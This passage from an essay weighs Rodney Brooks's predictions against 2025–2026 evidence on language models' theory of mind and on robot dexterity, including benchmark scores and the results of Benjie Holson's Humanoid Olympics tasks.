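*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) found the same pattern in three small open models. Llama-3.1-8B recognized what characters knew 99.4% of the time but predicted their behavior correctly only 28.9% of the time. A reminder raised that to 63.2%. Worked examples raised it to 66.0% but made the model's judgments of behavior worse. On another benchmark, which follows how people's mental states change over time, the same model was correct less than a third of the time, even with examples. These models are far weaker than the best of 2026, so their exact scores are weak evidence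 about current systems. But the results support the idea that models often have the relevant social knowledge and fail to use it.

### Acting on what others think

Results from games are more favorable. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models and 251 adults play two games against computer opponents. One was rock-paper-scissors with letters for the moves. The simplest opponent did not reason about the player, while the more sophisticated ones tried to anticipate the player's moves. GPT-5 adjusted how many steps ahead it reasoned to suit each opponent and did better than the people.

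In the other game, the player is an employee who decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. GPT-5 did about as well as the human players, and GPT-4.1 did much worse. But when the researchers asked GPT-4.1 to predict the employer's choice before making its own, it did about as well as the human players too.

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether models can plan actions that lead someone to hold a particular belief. On the false-belief tasks, GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time and the human participants about 55%. The other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did worse than the people.

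The difference from the Pringles stories is probably that these tasks make it obvious that someone else's mind matters. A player in a game of bluff has to think about the opponent, but nobody tells the reader of a story about moldy chips to consider what Mary can't see. If so, the models are worse at noticing when to reason about beliefs than at the reasoning itself. That is a serious weakness for Brooks, because he wanted systems that offer help without being asked, and in everyday life nobody would remind them to consider what other people believe.

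*LEVANTE-bench* adds a comparison with children of about the right age. On its theory-of-mind stories, the larger models made mistakes similar to those of the more able children, and the smallest models made mistakes similar to those of the less able ones. But the children's scores differed between questions about facts, emotions and false beliefs, while the models did about equally well on all three. Tan and colleagues had only a few dozen of these questions, and the questions are public, so they may have been in some models' training data. The results therefore don't show that a model understands people as well as an eight-year-old does.

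### Watching people

All of these tests put the social situation into words or simple choices, but an eight-year-old has to read it from what people do. There is much less evidence on whether models can do that. *BEARING* (2026) tested a basic case by giving models video and sound of real group conversations and asking whom each speaker was addressing. The best models were right 55–56% of the time, compared with 47.2% for always answering "group". A small classifier that used turn-taking, gaze and wording did almost as well as the best models.

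An advantage of eight or nine points over always giving the same answer is poor for a skill Brooks expected of four-year-olds, even though real conversations are messy and people watching the same recordings would presumably disagree about some remarks. It is also much worse than MiniCPM-o's results in the scripted scenes with Aria, which suggests that synthetic conversations make the problem look easier than it is.

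Deciding when to help is even harder, because the system has to work out what someone is trying to do, whether they are stuck, and whether they would welcome a suggestion. Researchers have started to work on this. *MindHelper* (2026), for example, describes a system that infers people's mental states to decide when to step in.

### Understanding humans as a six-year-old does

Brooks still expects that no robot before 2050 will have "any real idea" of humans in the way a six-year-old understands them. No score on a false-belief test would prove him wrong, because the tests measure performance and he gave no criterion for a real idea. The experiment on models' internal activity is closer to what he had in mind than any test score, but it shows only that a model represents a character's belief while reading a story.

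The tests are also much simpler than the situations a child faces. In a test, an AI system reads a few sentences containing every relevant fact and then answers a question about the one that matters. Without any prompting, a six-year-old may have to remember that her grandmother left the room before the cake arrived, and avoid spoiling the surprise at dinner. In January 2026, Brooks described the missing ability as an ongoing understanding of the world, which includes knowing what has changed since yesterday and what is likely to change tomorrow. Personal agents with lasting memory are a start, but most of their information comes from what people type, say or keep in their accounts.

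The prediction is about a robot, but the robot may not need much of a body. Brooks calls a machine situated if it responds directly to the world around it, and embodied if it physically acts on that world and feels the results. He counts a robot that can see, hear and talk, with fitting tone and facial expressions, as situated but not really embodied. By that distinction, a robot could come to understand people without learning to use its hands.

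## Can robots use their hands like a six-year-old?

A six-year-old who sees an object for the first time can usually tell whether to lift it with one hand, with two, with both arms and the chest, or not at all. If one hand is enough, the child chooses a grip and shapes the fingers to suit it before they touch anything. Brooks began his description of the dexterity milestone with this skill and added a long list of everyday tasks, including:

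- tying shoelaces, turning on faucets and writing legibly
- eating with chopsticks, even when the food is soft
- getting dressed, dressing a doll and folding clothes
- cutting vegetables and opening food containers, after a little instruction
- safely picking up a cat or a baby brother or sister

In 2008 Brooks also mentioned picking up a playing card from a table and handling unknown objects in a bag the child can't see into.

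The milestone is so hard because the robot has to do every task on the list in a place it has never been, with objects it has never seen. Brooks wrote in 2018 that no robot could do any of these tasks under those conditions. ECW, his imagined eldercare worker, would probably need to do all of them and be strong enough to lift and dress an adult.

### Why Brooks thinks robots need touch

*Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) explains why Brooks expects companies that build humanoid robots, such as Figure and Tesla, to fail at this. He has a commercial interest in the question. His company, Robust.AI, makes wheeled warehouse robots, and investors have asked him why it bothers when humanoids will supposedly take over most human jobs within two years. But he has also been in the humanoid business, through his previous company, Rethink Robotics, which sold thousands of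 robots with humanlike upper bodies.

The selling point of a humanoid is that it can step into a human job without any change to the workplace, so it needs hands about as good as a person's. The companies hope to get there by end-to-end learning, in which a neural network receives many examples of an input with the right output and learns everything in between. This has worked spectacularly for speech recognition, image labeling and text. Brooks argues that in all three cases engineers first put the input into a form that suits human senses or human language:

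- **Speech:** Software typically boosts the high frequencies that matter for consonants, cuts the sound into slices of about 25 milliseconds and splits each slice into frequency bands. Much of this comes from telephone engineers, who had to find out what a listener needs to hear to understand a caller.
- **Images:** Engineers arrange the camera's stream of numbers into a grid. They then use a convolutional network, which recognizes a cat in the same way wherever it appears in the picture. The design goes back to research on the visual cortex of cats and monkeys.
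- **Text:** Software breaks the text into words and common parts of words, such as "ing". GPT-3 turned each piece into 12,288 numbers that reflect how it resembles other pieces.

People already have ways to record speech, pictures and writing and send them to someone far away, but they have nothing comparable for touch. Touch is also complicated, since the hairless skin of a hand has about 17,000 pressure receptors, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks points to two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, with her fingertips anesthetized, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long.

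Brooks therefore thinks the companies are collecting the wrong data. Figure plans to teach its robots from first-person video of people doing chores. Tesla has workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they do things like fold T-shirts. Neither kind of video records what the hands feel. Brooks prefers an experiment at MIT in which a person wears a glove with a robot hand attached about 10 centimeters away. The robot hand copies the person's finger movements, and its sensors record what it touches.

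Brooks also thinks the companies are trying to learn the wrong thing. Their systems learn which movement to make in response to the current sensor readings. He suspects that people sometimes follow a plan and use touch to adjust it along the way. In January 2026, he wrote that he was confident both criticisms would hold for at least the next ten years. He was less sure of a more radical suggestion, that learning might not be the right approach at all.

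The comparison with text is the weakest part of the argument. Software learns most of the word pieces and their numbers from data, so engineers contributed less than they did for speech. Brooks also admits that language models did well without any experience of the physical world, which nearly everyone had thought they would need. Someone who says that robots can't become dexterous without touch could be making the same mistake.

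The match videos don't settle the matter either, because the woman had learned to light matches with feeling in her fingers and then suddenly lost it. One of Brooks's readers mentioned another woman who was born without a sense of touch, lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's, and that nobody without touch can reach into a bag they can't see into and pull out what they want. That seems right, and reaching into a bag is one of his own examples from 2008. But most of the other tasks on his list involve objects the person can see.

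### The case for more data

Physical Intelligence, a company that develops AI models to control many kinds of robot, has a different explanation for why hands are so hard. Its *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) attributes Moravec's paradox to a shortage of data. The web is full of text, but nobody posts instructions for how to move an arm while scrubbing a greasy pan, because everyone knows how to do it but can't put it into words. The company's solution is to train one model on many robot tasks, so that it can learn each new task from a small amount of extra data.

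Two of its researchers, Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg, argue in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* that a lack of intelligence, not hardware, has held robots back. Sequoia is an investor in the company. Generalist, a competitor, takes a similar view. According to the investor Joe Lonsdale, its GEN-1.5 model can learn in seconds to do simple tasks such as folding laundry.

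### Fifteen chores

In September 2025 Benjie Holson, a roboticist and colleague of Brooks's at Robust.AI, set a good test of these views. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, he challenged other roboticists to get robots to do fifteen household tasks, which Brooks cited in his essay as things any eight-year-old can do. Holson asked for uncut, normal-speed video of a general-purpose robot working autonomously, and he allowed the robot ten times as long as he had needed himself.

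He chose tasks that were beyond the methods of the time. Robots mostly learned from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely and repeats a short task hundreds of times while the system records it. These robots had little or no sense of touch, could do little with their fingers beyond opening and closing them, and seemed to be precise only to within one to three centimeters.

The table lists the tasks and who had done them by April 2026. PI stands for Physical Intelligence.

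| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob (IHMC Robotics, in 18 seconds) | Self-closing push door (unclaimed in early 2026) | Self-closing pull door (PI) |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt (PI) | Turn a sock inside out (PI) | Hang up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out and fasten a button (unclaimed in early 2026) |
| Tools | Clean a window with spray and paper towels (PI) | Make a peanut butter sandwich (PI) | Unlock a door with a key (PI, under easier rules) |
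| Fingertips | Roll up matched socks (Sunday Robotics) | Use a dog poop bag (PI) | Peel an orange by hand (Robotera) |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter with a sponge (PI) | Clean peanut butter off the robot's own hand (PI) | Wash a greasy pan (PI) |

Holson had expected the hardest tasks to take a year or more, but robots did nearly all of them within three months. Physical Intelligence did most of its tasks with less than nine hours of training data each. It also used the same data to train an ordinary vision-language model that had no earlier training on robot data. That model never succeeded, and on average it completed only 9% of each task. This is strong evidence for the company's claim that broad training on robot data makes new tasks easier to learn.

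The robots were unreliable, however. On average, they succeeded in 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way through a task. The set-up also made some tasks easier. Holson wanted someone to drop the keys into the robot's hand, but Physical Intelligence had its robot pick up the key from a table. For some tasks, the company used arms on a fixed base. It didn't count peeling an orange as a success because the robot used a metal tool, which was against the rules. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* credits the company with 11 of the 15 tasks, one more than the table shows, perhaps because it counted the orange.

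These results are awkward for Brooks because the robots had no force sensors and only simple two-fingered grippers. Holson had thought that spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force and that turning a key would require nimble fingers, but he admits in remarks reprinted in *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* (2026) that he was wrong about both. He told Scientific American that a camera on the wrist lets the robot judge force by sight, because it shows the rubber on the fingers bending as they grip and the bread sinking as the knife presses on it.

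Brooks could fairly reply that the data came from people operating robots, so the results don't show that videos of human hands are enough. None of the fifteen tasks involves finding something by feel. When the magazine asked Holson how a robot might find keys in a pocket, he said nobody knows yet.

Robots fall furthest short of the milestone in applying their skills to new conditions. A six-year-old who can turn one sock inside out can do it with other socks, but Holson warned that the robot might fail with a different sock, another table or other lighting. He estimated that each step toward generality takes about ten times as much data.

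In April 2026 a robot from the Chinese company Robotera peeled an orange with its bare hands, according to GMT8 Press's *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026). Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics* reports that the robot worked autonomously and took 1 minute 47 seconds, while Physical Intelligence's robot took 2 minutes 46 seconds with a tool. Robotera's robot also turned a sock inside out in about a minute after training on 120 examples. Robots were clearly getting faster and needed fewer examples, but the training was still for one particular task.

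### New kitchens, shoelaces and living things

Other results come closer to meeting Brooks's condition of new places and new objects. In April 2025, before he wrote his essay, Physical Intelligence announced that its π0.5 model could control a wheeled robot to clean up a kitchen or bedroom it had never been in. A year later, its π0.7 model operated an air fryer that was almost entirely absent from its training, as The Rundown Robotics reported. It also matched or outperformed specialist models at making coffee and doing laundry. It needed a person to talk it through longer jobs, such as cooking a sweet potato, but Brooks also allowed six-year-olds a little instruction.

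In October 2026 the company began offering its models to other robot makers, who can upload their own data and fine-tune the models for their machines. This suggests a new job often still requires new training.

Figure started using touch with Helix 02, a system it introduced early in 2026, four months after Brooks criticized the company for relying on video. The system uses touch sensors and cameras in the robot's palms. According to *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*, the robot performed 61 actions in a row without human control, in a four-minute task that combined walking with handling objects. It also used its hips and feet to help its hands. Brooks had complained that robots never do this, although people do it all the time.

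Robots have made less progress on tying shoelaces. Google DeepMind showed two robot arms tying a shoelace in 2024, after people had demonstrated the task thousands of times by teleoperation. But in *The Real Robotics Timeline w/ Ken Goldberg*, an episode of The Investor's Podcast, the roboticist explains why tying shoelaces is still too complex for robots. The demonstration doesn't necessarily contradict him, since a robot that has practiced on a few shoes in a laboratory may be unable to tie a muddy boot on a child's foot.

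Researchers have studied robots' use of chopsticks less carefully. Inspenet's *STAR1 humanoid robot surprised by showing off its new abilities* describes a promotional video in which a Robotera humanoid uses chopsticks accurately, but such a video can't show how often the robot fails.

Dressing someone is harder for a robot than folding clothes. Physical Intelligence couldn't attempt the dress shirt because its gripper was too wide for the sleeve, and Holson guessed in 2025 that the task was three to ten years away. Dressing a person also means touching someone who moves and can get hurt. In January 2026, Brooks wrote that no robot could sense and control force well enough to safely help a frail person into bed or off the toilet. Picking up a cat would be difficult for the same reason.

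Walking robots pose another danger because they can fall on people. A robot twice as large in every dimension weighs about eight times as much, so it puts roughly eight times as much energy into the same movements. Brooks advises people to stay at least three meters from a full-size walking humanoid, which is too far away for it to caress a grandparent, another item on his list.

The World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026 showed how uneven robots' abilities are. Two humanoids beat Usain Bolt's 100-meter world record and then crashed into a padded wall, according to Scientific American's *The humanoid robot ‘Olympics’ is as ridiculous as it is impressive*. But Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress — and flaws* (2026) reported that humanoids struggled to hammer nails. They seem to have done better with tweezers, and this impressed one reporter more than the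 sprint did, according to AInauten's *The Humanoids at China’s Robot Games Were Faster Than Usain Bolt*.

It is often unclear how much a robot is doing on its own. In January 2026, Brooks wrote that humanoid companies publish videos of autonomous manipulation but use teleoperation whenever they demonstrate their robots in person. Customers can order a $20,000 home robot from the company 1X, but its employees will control the robot remotely some of the time to teach it new tasks, according to a newspaper article reposted by Robust AI.

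In early 2026, Holson published a second, harder set of tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*. One is to open a granola bar, which he included because his wife, a preschool teacher, told him that children need help with snack packaging. He thought robots had "the dexterity of a three year old with the patience of a computer". His verdict is informal, but he is a parent who builds robots, which is close to the kind of judge Brooks had in mind. It seems about right on the evidence of 2026, though a three-year-old would adapt to a strange kitchen much more easily than a robot, and few three-year-olds could unlock a door with a key.

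### Brooks's dates for robot hands

In 2018, Brooks predicted that dexterous robot hands would become generally available between 2030 and 2040, adding "I hope!" to the later date. In his January 2026 review, he wrote that progress on articulated hands, which have jointed fingers, had been very slow and that learning methods had failed to speed it up. Suction grippers had improved much more. They now pick objects out of jumbled piles far better than any robot with fingers, partly because their soft cups adapt to each object's shape.

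His comment about learning is hard to reconcile with Physical Intelligence's work with sandwiches and socks the month before. He may have meant only jointed fingers, which Physical Intelligence didn't use. If so, he was right about the fingers but overlooked how much learning had improved what robots could do with simple grippers. Robotera's demonstration with an orange three months later is some evidence that jointed fingers are catching up.

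In 2025 Brooks also predicted that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. In January he added that it might still improve markedly by then, which makes the prediction hard to refute. Robots could load dishwashers in a million homes and their dexterity could still seem pathetic compared to a watchmaker's. A comparison with six-year-olds would be easier to judge.

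Brooks did not change his dates for robot hands in his mid-2026 update. In it, he dismisses most home demonstrations as theater on "movie sets" with wide, clear walkways and no people around. That is a fair criticism of many promotional videos, but he doesn't discuss Holson's tasks or the π0.7 results.

Brooks and his colleague Holson disagree less about products than about demonstrations. Holson used to think home robots were at least 15 years away, and now says at least six. He points out that Waymo's cars were driving on public roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, likewise argues that making something work at scale is far harder than making it work for the first few dozen customers. Reliability matters a great deal for a product, and to some extent for the milestone too, since people wouldn't trust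 a child to hold the cat if she dropped it half the time.

Brooks has also begun to doubt that robots should copy human hands. In January he suggested that "the new dexterity may turn out to be special purpose", with different grippers for fruit, for clothing and for lifting elderly people. A robot with these grippers might do everything on his 2018 list without humanlike fingers. He never required machines to work the way children do, so such a robot could reach the milestone even if his prediction about robot hands proved wrong.
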